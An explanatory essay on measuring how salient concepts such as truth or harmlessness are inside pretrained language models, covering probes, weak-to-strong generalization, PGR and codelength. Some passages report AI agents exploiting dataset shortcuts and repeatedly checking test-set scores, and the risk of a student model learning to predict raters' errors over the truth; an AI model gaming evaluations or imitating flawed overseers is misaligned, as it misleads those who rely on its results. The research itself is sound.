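# Measuring how salient a concept is inside a pretrained language model

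## What salience means and why it is measured

The salience of a concept in a language model is how readily the model uses that concept, rather than a rival, when little in its prompt or its training labels points to it. A concept here is any property that sorts inputs into classes: true and false statements, say, or harmful and harmless requests. People who train models care about salience because it may decide how good their supervision has to be. If a model already represents truthfulness prominently, a handful of flawed labels might be enough to turn it into a usable judge of truth. If the representation is faint, the same labels might yield little more than a copy of the labellers' mistakes. (Salience also names the importance of a piece of content within a text, which Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*,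 studied through the summaries that models write; that is a different subject.)

### Base models, activations, probes and prompts

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) defines as a pretrained model without any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Assistants such as ChatGPT are base models fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings. Researchers mostly measure salience in base models because fine-tuning can itself make a concept more prominent.

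While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe is a classifier that takes them as input while the model's own weights stay fixed. Write h for the list of activations at the last token of a statement. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks w and b so that p lands near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. A probe can only weigh and add. When it works on new statements, a single direction in the space of activations separates the two classes, and the probe itself has done very little of the work.

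A prompt is the text the model continues. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) turns base models into classifiers by ending the prompt with "I think this Claim is" and measuring the probabilities the model gives "True" and "False" as the next word. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some answered questions before it.

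### When the supervisor is the weaker party

Fine-tuning on human judgments works well as long as people can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when people no longer can. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Reviewers could still label it, but their labels would be weak, meaning that they come from a supervisor less able than the model and are therefore partly wrong.

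This has already happened on narrow tasks. Wen and colleagues had five annotators guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right on about 60% of test pairs, while a model given correct labels to learn from reached 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

Burns and colleagues had no generally superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a far larger base model on those labels. The larger model nearly always outperformed its supervisor, though it could have learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors. They call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. Its size depended on the task. On common language benchmarks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2 typically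 closed about half of the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On the human ratings of chatbot replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, large models usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Salience is a possible explanation. The pretrained model may already represent many of the relevant concepts, so that the labels only have to indicate the right one. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) offer the intuition that more salient capabilities should be easier to elicit. They look at two notions of salience: how easily one can prompt a model to do a task, and how linearly the model's activations represent it. They suggest that weak labels helped so little on the ChatGPT ratings because base models may not saliently represent which of two replies is better.

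They tried to raise the salience directly by giving the large model extra next-token training on the ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings. The share of the gap that weak labels closed then rose by roughly 10–20%, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. This supports the intuition, but the extra text may have done more than make the topic prominent. They acknowledge in the 2023 version that some replies may have come from humans or stronger models, so the large model may have learned something else from them. The same version lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its questions for future work.

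Later theory takes a similar view. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network, specialised to one task, that supervises a larger one. It treats the larger network's gain as the elicitation of features from latent knowledge. It also cites evidence that weak labels can elicit capabilities through a linear probe alone, with the strong model's pretrained representations unchanged.

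### Present, cheap to reach, preferred

The word "salience" conflates three claims about a concept: that it is present in the activations, that it is easy to access, and that the model uses it over rival features when the evidence is ambiguous. A rival feature is another property of the same inputs that a method may pick up instead of the intended concept.

A dataset of political statements shows how the three can differ. In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) collected 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, whose editors had rated each one on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire". They include Nancy Pelosi's promise that everybody would have lower rates under the health care law, rated "false", and Donald Trump's claim that gross domestic product is never below zero, rated "pants on fire". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan,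 Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use the dataset with two uncorrelated labels per statement, one for factual correctness and one for political stance.

Suppose someone trains a linear probe on a model's activations for these statements, using thousands of correct truth labels. If the probe classifies new statements well, truth is present in the activations. A separate probe for political leaning may do just as well, in which case both concepts are present, but these results don't show which is more salient.

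Now suppose labels are limited, and the probe for leaning reaches 90% accuracy after 20 labels while the probe for truth needs 2,000 (both numbers are invented). Truth is as present as before, but it is much harder to extract. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measures this difficulty in bits, as the length of the shortest message that would convey all the labels to a receiver who already has the model's encodings of the texts. The number reflects both how much of a feature there is to extract and how hard it is to extract.

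A model's preference between two concepts is visible only when the labels fit both. For example, a model might be given only true left-wing statements, labelled "yes", and false right-wing statements, labelled "no". Both "true" and "left-wing" explain every label. The model "prefers" whichever concept it follows when it then labels a false left-wing statement, and the word means no more than that. When there are no labels, only the prompt can indicate that the task is about truth. Canavan and colleagues found that, without labels, nearly every method they applied to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

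They take this as a sign that leaning is the more salient feature. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but weak knowledge of the facts would produce a similar pattern. Such statements are hard to judge. Wang's best classifier picked the right one of six ratings 27% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common rating, though it dates from 2017 and didn't use a large pretrained model. Ranking a concept against other concepts is meaningful only if the concept is present in the model.

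During pretraining, models can also learn to represent a feature before they prefer to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, on tasks where a linguistic rule and a surface rule explained the labels equally well. Models with relatively little pretraining already represented both kinds of feature, but a bias toward the linguistic kind appeared only beyond a billion words of pretraining text. A small amount of evidence could also change which rule a model followed. For one feature of word form, models pretrained on 100 million and on one billion words robustly followed the linguistic rule only once the two rules predicted different labels for 1% of the fine-tuning examples.

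*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that Lovering and colleagues, in earlier work, could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how extractable the feature was after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. If this holds widely, the number of labels a probe needs to learn a feature is a fair stand-in for how strongly the model prefers to use that feature, and it is much easier to measure.

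Rival concepts can also be entangled inside a model even when a dataset keeps them apart. Fulay and colleagues removed explicitly political content from their training data, then fine-tuned base models to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. When the models scored matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, the left-leaning side got the higher average score in 11 of 12 cases. Stylistic quirks might explain this for one of the four training datasets, but the cause is unknown for the other three.

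Of the three senses, preference bears most directly on weak labels, because weak labels are ambiguous by construction. They fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, gives this a Bayesian reading, which one can write as

odds of truth over heuristic, after the labels = prior odds × P(labels | truth) / P(labels | heuristic)

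The last factor is below 1, so it lowers the odds of the truth. The prior odds, which are the student's salience, have to be high enough to compensate. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for truth and that each label on which truth and the heuristic disagree halves them. After nine such labels, truth is still favored by about 2 to 1, but after the tenth the heuristic is slightly favored. So more weak labels can make the result worse. Burns and colleagues saw something similar on the ChatGPT ratings, where the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisor often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data.

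A strong prior helps only if it favors the intended concept. EleutherAI note that a student repeatedly retrained on its own labels might drift to whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function is related to the task. Burns and colleagues are particularly worried that a student could learn to predict what a human rater would say. That concept fits human labels perfectly, including the errors, and they expect it to be salient in future models. Pretraining exposed their student models to plenty of human writing but gave them no comparable reason to represent a small neural network's mistakes, so their results may make the real problem look easier than it will be.

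### Safety traits and capability traits

A safety trait is a concept about conduct that developers want a model to respect, such as honesty or harmlessness. A capability trait is a concept about competence at a task, such as whether a solution is correct or which chess move is best. Some traits involve both. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, where a model reports what it believes, from truthfulness, where what it reports is true. Truthfulness takes knowledge as well as good conduct, so a test on PolitiFact statements falls somewhere between the two kinds of trait. That test also measures whether a model recognizes a concept, which doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Similarly, a base model whose activations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones will not necessarily refuse the harmful ones.

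Whether safety traits or technical skills are more salient matters because good supervision is scarce. If safety traits are more salient, people who can no longer check a model's technical work could still label its conduct imperfectly, and fine-tuning on those labels might be enough to bring out the intended concept. The careful, expensive labels could then go to the hard technical tasks. The opposite order would be bad, because the same flawed labels would raise a model's competence well above the supervisor's level while its conduct stayed close to what the supervisor can verify.

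There are arguments both for and against expecting safety traits to be more salient. Ordinary text contains far more about lying and harm than about the best move in a given chess position, which suggests that pretraining should make safety traits prominent. The evidence against this is the poor result on the ChatGPT ratings, the task in Burns and colleagues' study closest to what developers want from an assistant. But a preference between two chatbot replies can depend on accuracy or tone as easily as on harm, so it is a poor test of any single safety trait.

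### Four ways to put a number on it

Researchers can count how few labels a linear probe needs to classify well, or how many bits it takes to encode the labels. They can prompt the model, with or without answered examples, and score its answers. They can also test whether a method that uses no labels finds the concept. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for example, searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another, while Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fits a probe that gives opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation. Finally, they can decompose the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and measure how strongly, how often and how cleanly the concept appears among those features.

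These measures can disagree. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, and the researchers describe the concept as not salient. Yet a linear probe would probably need very few labels to learn whether a poem contains the word "sun".

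## Choosing concepts and measuring what weak labels elicit

To learn which measure of salience predicts the effect of weak labels, an experimenter needs a way to score that effect and a set of concepts that differ in salience but in as little else as possible. Most published results instead compare tasks that differ in several ways at once.

### Matching the concepts

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and ratings of chatbot replies. Every language item was a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would score 50%. In chess the model had to write out the best move, so random guessing would score close to zero. For the ratings, the model scored each of two replies, and the higher-scoring reply counted as its choice. The large model made two passes through the language data, five through the chess puzzles and one through the ratings, and only the language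 runs had a rule for stopping early. Any of these differences could change how much weak labels elicit, so a difference in results between chess and chatbot ratings doesn't by itself show a difference in salience.

Format is the easiest of these to fix. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into items that paired the question with one candidate answer, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question. A chess task could do the same by showing a position and a proposed move and asking whether the move is the best one. Each position would appear twice, once with the right move and once with a plausible wrong move.

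The classes also need to be balanced. If 80% of the statements in a dataset are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 80% without representing truth. Burns and colleagues dropped items at random from any class that made up more than 55% of a language dataset. A dataset that is balanced overall can still be imbalanced within subgroups. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a dataset of correct and incorrect programs and balanced it at every level of difficulty. Otherwise a model could have scored well by answering "incorrect" whenever the problem looked hard.

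Difficulty is harder to match because it can be defined in several ways. Chess puzzles come with a rating based on how people fare against them. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues tried measuring an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right after training on correct labels. They also had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier. GPT-4's ranking agreed with human difficulty levels in mathematics, but in some language tasks it rated longer questions as harder even when the extra context may have made them easier. Human ratings are safer than model size for research on salience. Small models may get an item right precisely because the concept is prominent in it, and matching items by model size would then remove part of the difference that the experiment is supposed to measure.

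The reference labels, which the experimenter treats as correct, are never perfectly reliable. If a random share e of them is wrong, a model whose real accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random, real accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% are measured as 58%, 66% and 74%. All differences shrink by the same factor, so random label errors make a concept look harder without changing the ranking of the models. Systematic errors are worse. If both the reference raters and the weak supervisor favor long replies, a student that learns to do the same will get credit for it. This is a concern when comparing harmlessness, where the reference is human opinion, with chess, where a chess program can determine the correct answer.

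Finally, the concepts should have similar strong ceilings, meaning that the large model does about equally well on each when trained with correct labels. EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with a half-billion-parameter model supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They excluded four of their 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect on them. Three of the four came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and so were among the datasets closest to a safety trait. When a very small model almost never errs on moral questions, it may be using a shortcut in the data. Dropping saturated datasets can remove more safety traits than capability traits, so researchers comparing the two should report which datasets they dropped.

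### A control concept and a known rival

Each set of texts also needs a control concept, a property that the model can learn from labels but that should not be salient to it. One example is the poem task, in which the "better" poem is the one that mentions the sun. For a set of true and false statements, the control could be whether a statement mentions a place. If a few weak labels elicit the control as readily as they elicit truth, the labels account for the result, and it is little evidence that truth is salient. The control should have a ceiling similar to the main concept's, because any real concept would look salient next to a property that the model can't learn at all, such as whether the number of letters is prime.

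The experimenter should also know at least one rival feature and record it for every item. Rivals are easy to miss. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways of training a strong model on weak labels. The researchers had already put substantial effort into removing patterns that give the answers away, but the agents found more. In the mathematics dataset, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. In the programming dataset, the agents could group solutions by which language model had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. Neither shortcut depends on the weak labels or on what the strong model knows about mathematics or programming. Both also worked on the separate test sets that the researchers had built from different or harder problems, so changing the source of the problems isn't enough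 to expose a rival.

A better test set includes examples that the concept and the rival would label differently, such as false left-wing statements when the concept is truth and the rival is political leaning. If the rival is length, the set needs equal numbers of long true, short true, long false and short false statements, so that a model that labels by length scores only 50% on truth.

### Why the strong model has to be a base model

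Assistant training uses many human labels about the concepts under study, such as whether a reply is honest or harmful. If an experimenter then elicits harmlessness with 50 weak labels, those labels may only be reactivating what far more good labels taught earlier. The model under study should therefore be a base model, though the supervisor doesn't have to be. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, for example, used a small chat model to supervise a larger base model.

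Base models are less distinct from assistants than they used to be. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contains many conversations with assistants, and some developers add text written by earlier chat models to their pretraining data. Recent base models have therefore trained on many examples of assistants refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. If harmlessness is salient in one of these models, the reason may be those examples rather than ordinary human writing.

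Some evidence suggests that ordinary writing contributes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations of two fine-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that is associated with their assistant persona. The researchers added this direction to the activations of the corresponding base models and had them complete sentences in which speakers describe themselves. The completions shifted toward helpful kinds of people and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose much less often. The researchers conclude that the assistant persona mainly inherits from helpful and harmless human characters that the base model already represents. But both models date from 2024, so their pretraining text could already have included many assistant conversations.

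Running the same concepts and controls on base models from before and after late 2022 can help test whether assistant text in the training data affects salience. Newer models are also more capable, so comparing how the concepts rank within each model is more useful than comparing raw scores across models. If harmlessness ranks above chess only in the newer models, assistant text is a likely reason.

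Pretraining leakage also affects capability traits. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games between fairly strong players, and probably simple science questions like those in one of the language datasets. Burns and colleagues suspect that this makes their results too optimistic, since a superhuman model may have abilities that no one demonstrated in its training text. They expect this leakage to inflate results for prompting more than for fine-tuning, but they hadn't tested this.

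### The protocol and the performance gap recovered

With the concepts chosen, the usual way to measure what weak labels elicit has five steps:

1. Set aside a test set with correct labels, and split the remaining data in half. Items that share a question or a premise go in the same half.
2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half with correct labels. Its accuracy on the test set is the weak performance.
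3. Have the small model label the second half. For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues kept its probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", and didn't round them.
4. Fine-tune the large base model on these labels. Its accuracy on the test set is the weak-to-strong performance.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy on the test set is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

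PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0. One that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative value.

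An experiment on images shows how much PGR depends on the ceiling. To rule out leaks from pretraining, Burns and colleagues used DINO models, which learn from images without any labels. They trained linear probes on these models with labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student based on the stronger DINO model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The student based on the weaker one reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The stronger model gained almost twice as many points over AlexNet but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. Likewise, when two concepts have different ceilings, the one with the larger gain in accuracy can have the lower PGR.

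The formula can use scores other than accuracy. EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines PGR using excess risk, which is a model's error minus the lowest possible error. PGR values computed with different measures aren't directly comparable.

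PGR becomes unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. For example, scores of 78% for the supervisor, 79% for the student and 80% for the ceiling again give a PGR of 0.5. On a test set of 1,000 items, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the student's score changes by that much, the PGR moves by 0.65, to −0.15 or 1.15. With the original gap of 20 points, the same change moves it by less than 0.07. The measured gap is also uncertain, and an unlucky sample could make it zero or negative. With a gap of 2 points, reducing the error in the PGR to 0.05 would take about 160,000 test items, or somewhat fewer if the analysis takes into account that all three models answer the same items.

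Several of EleutherAI's probe results had PGRs so low that the chart omits them. Such a value can result from a modest loss of accuracy on a dataset with a small gap or from a probe that failed completely. One such value can dominate an average over datasets. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting medians across their language tasks. Another option is to choose models with a large gap, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did. Reports of a PGR should include the three scores used to calculate it.

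A more serious problem with using PGR to study salience is that the supervisor is usually a pretrained language model too, so a concept that is prominent in the large model may also be prominent in the small one. The supervisor then scores well and leaves little gap to recover, so the PGR of a very salient concept is noisy or unusable. To avoid this, an experimenter can give every concept weak labels of the same accuracy, for example by training the supervisor on fewer examples for concepts it learns easily.

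### Counting weak labels

Another option is to count the weak labels the student needs to reach a fixed share of its ceiling. The experimenter trains separate copies of the strong model on 10, 20, 40 and more weak labels, and records the smallest number at which test accuracy passes the threshold. With a ceiling of 80% and a share of 90%, the threshold is 72%. If the student needs 40 weak labels to pass it for truth and 640 for the best chess move (invented numbers), truth is easier to elicit. This measure avoids dividing by a small gap, and it is closer to the practical question of how much weak supervision a developer would have to buy.

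On yes-or-no tasks, it is better to set the threshold at 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling than at 90% of the ceiling itself. Otherwise a concept with a ceiling of 55% would pass at 49.5%, which is worse than guessing. For a ceiling of 80%, the threshold would be 77%. It should also be above the supervisor's own accuracy, or a student could pass just by imitating the supervisor. Some concepts will never pass, and their label count should be recorded as "more than the largest number tried". Results with few labels depend heavily on which items are in the sample, so each label count should be tested with several random draws. Accuracy can fall again as weak labels are added, so the whole curve should be reported as well as the point where it first crosses the threshold.

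*Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a ratio that compares the student with a strong model trained on a limited number of correct labels. This comparison helps show whether weak labels were the best use of the money, which PGR and the label count don't. If the model trained on correct labels has the lower error, there was no point in collecting weak labels. The trade-off depends on the price of each kind of label.

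### Random and systematic label errors

Equally accurate weak labels can have very different effects. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on a dataset of science questions. When the supervisor was a probe with access to only some of the activations available to the student, the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. In another version, they randomly flipped correct labels until the accuracy was the same, and the student did much better than its labels because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When they added random errors to a limited supervisor's labels, the student averaged those out but kept the systematic errors, so it recovered roughly that supervisor's original performance.

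They then tested fine-tuning on three language datasets, keeping the error rate constant but varying which labels they flipped. They flipped labels at random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, on the items where the ceiling model was least confident, or on the items where it was confident and correct. The PGR varied widely between these versions. When the errors fell on the longest texts, the student quickly learned to reproduce that pattern. With random errors, its accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

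In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every prompt that revealed the weak label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could easily copy the supervisor. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, although the student was the same model and presumably represented the concept as well as before. A low PGR can therefore mean either that the concept is not very salient or that the supervisor is easy to imitate.

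Real supervisors make errors that are partly predictable, and students learn them surprisingly fast. The student learns the supervisor's habits, which also apply to new examples, whereas a model ordinarily overfits by memorizing examples it has seen many times. This would explain why accuracy can drop within a single pass (epoch) through the data. To measure the lost accuracy, Burns and colleagues checked the student against the true labels during training and picked the point where it did best. The PGR at that point was higher than at the end of training, by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot ratings and about 15 on the language tasks. They call this cheating, since nobody would have the true labels in practice, and picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the gain. On the language tasks, using weak labels on held-out items to decide when to stop recovered only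 about a third of the difference. An experimenter who compares concepts should fix one stopping rule for all of them in advance.

On the chatbot ratings, accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and usually kept rising when they were closer in size. Larger students still reproduced their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

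Random label errors can also do harm. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) trained small neural networks on tabular data with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. The networks gradually memorized the wrong labels, and their accuracy on the training data increasingly exceeded their accuracy on new data. With clean labels, this gap disappeared. The networks trained for dozens of epochs on small datasets, which is very different from giving a pretrained language model one or two passes over the data, but closer to training it repeatedly on 40 weak labels, as the label-counting method might require.

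Weak labels for different concepts should therefore match in both accuracy and how predictable their errors are. A simple check is to run each concept twice, once with the supervisor's labels and once with correct labels flipped at random to the same accuracy. If truth ranks above chess in both versions, the ranking doesn't depend on one supervisor's particular mistakes. If truth ranks above chess only with the supervisor's labels, the supervisor's errors on truth were probably harder to imitate.

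### A toy model of salience as a prior

In the Bayesian reading of salience, a more salient concept has a higher prior. A toy model with invented numbers can give a rough sense of the quantities involved. The student's prior covers two hypotheses: the labels follow the truth, or they follow a rival feature. Each hypothesis matches a fixed share of the labels. Each label multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them.

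A concept that isn't salient might have prior odds of 1 to 1,000 against a rival hypothesis that the labels are random, which gives every label a probability of 1/2. If the labels are clean, the true concept gives each one a probability of 1, so each label doubles the odds in its favor. Ten labels multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the concept slightly more likely than the rival.

Now suppose a quarter of the labels are randomly wrong. The truth gives a right label a probability of 3/4 and a wrong one a probability of 1/4. A right label therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a wrong label halves them. Counted in bits, where one bit is a doubling, the average gain per label is

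0.75 × log₂(1.5) − 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.19 bits

Odds of 1,000 to 1 are about 10 bits, so it takes about 53 labels on average to make the two hypotheses equally likely. In a particular run, the odds after 53 labels could easily be 30 to 1 in either direction. It takes roughly 120 labels to have a 95% chance that the true hypothesis is the more likely one.

In the opposite case, the concept is salient but the supervisor's mistakes follow a rule. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth over the supervisor's rule of thumb, but the truth matches 75% of the weak labels and the rule matches 95%. On average, a label has a surprisal of 0.81 bits under the truth and 0.29 bits under the rule. Each label therefore shifts the odds toward the rule by about 0.52 bits on average, which cancels the truth's prior advantage after about 19 labels.

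A stronger prior doesn't help much. Even prior odds of a million to one in favor of the truth would last for only 38 labels. Yet Burns and colleagues trained students on thousands of weak labels, and nearly all of them still did better than their supervisors. In the toy model, no reasonable prior could explain this. More plausibly, the students had no rival concept that matched the labels so well. If the best available rival and the truth each match 75% of the labels, then the labels don't change the prior odds between them, however many there are. This fits the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, and the collapse in PGR when the prompt revealed the weak label. It suggests that the prior for the truth matters most when labels are few, and that how well the student can predict its supervisor matters more when there are many.

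The toy model makes strong assumptions. There are only two hypotheses, the labels are independent, and the student already knows how often each hypothesis is wrong. The student also applies one hypothesis to every item, whereas a real student could follow the truth on easy items and the supervisor on the rest. The model leaves out capability, because it assumes that a student that has settled on the truth judges it perfectly. Fine-tuning also differs from Bayesian updating in that its results depend on the learning rate and the number of passes, and it can memorize individual labels, which the toy student can't.

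Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, give a more formal version. They treat a language model as a weighted mixture of concepts, in which examples in the prompt shift the weights. In one example, the target concept is talking like a pirate. The small model Falcon 7B answers in the right voice but names John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman. Fine-tuning a stronger model on such answers can teach it the mistakes along with the voice. When they instead put some of the weak answers in GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer the question itself, it kept the pirate voice and correctly named Paul Newman. They prove that, within their framework, this method overcomes the limits of plain fine-tuning, but the proof assumes that the weak model's bias doesn't favor any other concept in the mixture. This assumption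 excludes the dangerous rival in the toy model, and it would be hard to defend for human raters, who might consistently prefer replies that sound confident.

One method devised by the agents of Wen, Qiu and colleagues applies the Bayesian idea. It takes its prior from the base model's preference between two replies, estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of items, and combines the two to correct the labels. On a dataset of chat preferences it reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked, which probably inflated the result. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained only half a point, which was within noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the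 researchers suspect that better prompting would have elicited stronger ones.

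## Measuring how few labels a probe needs

Counting weak labels means retraining the large model many times. A narrower experiment, which takes much less compute, is to count how many correct labels a linear probe needs to read a concept off the model's activations. The model stays frozen, so the experimenter can run each text through it once, save the activations and train thousands of small probes on them. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes software that traces a whole learning curve in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Because the labels are correct, a supervisor's mistakes can't affect the result.

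### Drawing the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every text through the base model and save the activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Set aside a large test set.
3. Train a fresh probe on 8 labels, then on 16, 32, 64 and so on, and record each probe's accuracy and loss on the test set.
4. Repeat this with many random draws of training examples.
5. Plot the median and the spread at every size.

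A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that always answers 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A loss of 0.3 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 81% for the correct label.

For a statement that is true or false, experimenters usually probe the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. This works less well for concepts that show up in one phrase of a longer text. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested linear classifiers on the activations of a fine-tuned Llama model, using texts labelled for emotions. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Using the last token gave 0.21, averaging over all tokens gave 0.28, and using only the tokens with the strongest response gave 0.45. An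 experimenter who compared joy with truth at the last token would therefore put joy at a disadvantage that has little to do with salience.

Validation labels are easy to leave out of the count. If someone trains a probe on 8 labels but picks its layer and settings with 1,000 validation labels, the probe has used 1,008 labels. Researchers should either fix the layer and settings in advance or include the validation labels in the total.

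Repeated draws matter most when the training set is smallest, because a sample of 8 examples may happen to include 7 true statements or none about geography. Whitney and colleagues averaged over eight resampled datasets in one experiment and four in another. With only 8 or 16 labels, more draws would be sensible, since they take very little compute.

### Why final accuracy misleads

With enough labels, a probe can score well on almost anything. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used about 950,000 labelled words to train probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, with each distinct word given the same tag wherever it appeared. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random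 tags. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo would seem to represent the random tags better than the parts of speech.

Accuracy also barely distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech probes still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

Accuracy at one small label count can mislead in the other direction. Whitney and colleagues give a theoretical example with two representations of the same data. One contains the right answer with some random errors, so a probe does well immediately but never improves. The other contains raw data from which a probe can learn to predict the answer perfectly, given enough labels. The first therefore looks better only when labels are few. A rival feature can produce the same early plateau. If political leaning agrees with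 truth on 85% of a dataset, a probe may reach 85% accuracy after a few labels by detecting leaning instead of truth. Only the rest of the curve, or a test set where the two differ, would reveal this.

### Online codelength

A single number that takes the whole curve into account is the online codelength. Voita and Titov explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's activations for every text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. A label that the probe considered likely costs little, while a surprising label costs a lot. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

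L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and S is the number of blocks. The term pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose there are 128 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 8, 8, 16, 32 and 64. All figures here are invented.

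| Labels the probe has trained on | Labels in the next block | Concept A: bits per label | Concept A: bits for the block | Concept B: bits per label | Concept B: bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 19.2 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Total | 128 | | 48.8 | | 66.4 |

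Concept B's labels take 17.6 more bits to send because its probe needed more examples before it predicted well. Comparing the probes only at the end of training would hide this difference in salience, since both end with a loss of 0.3 bits.

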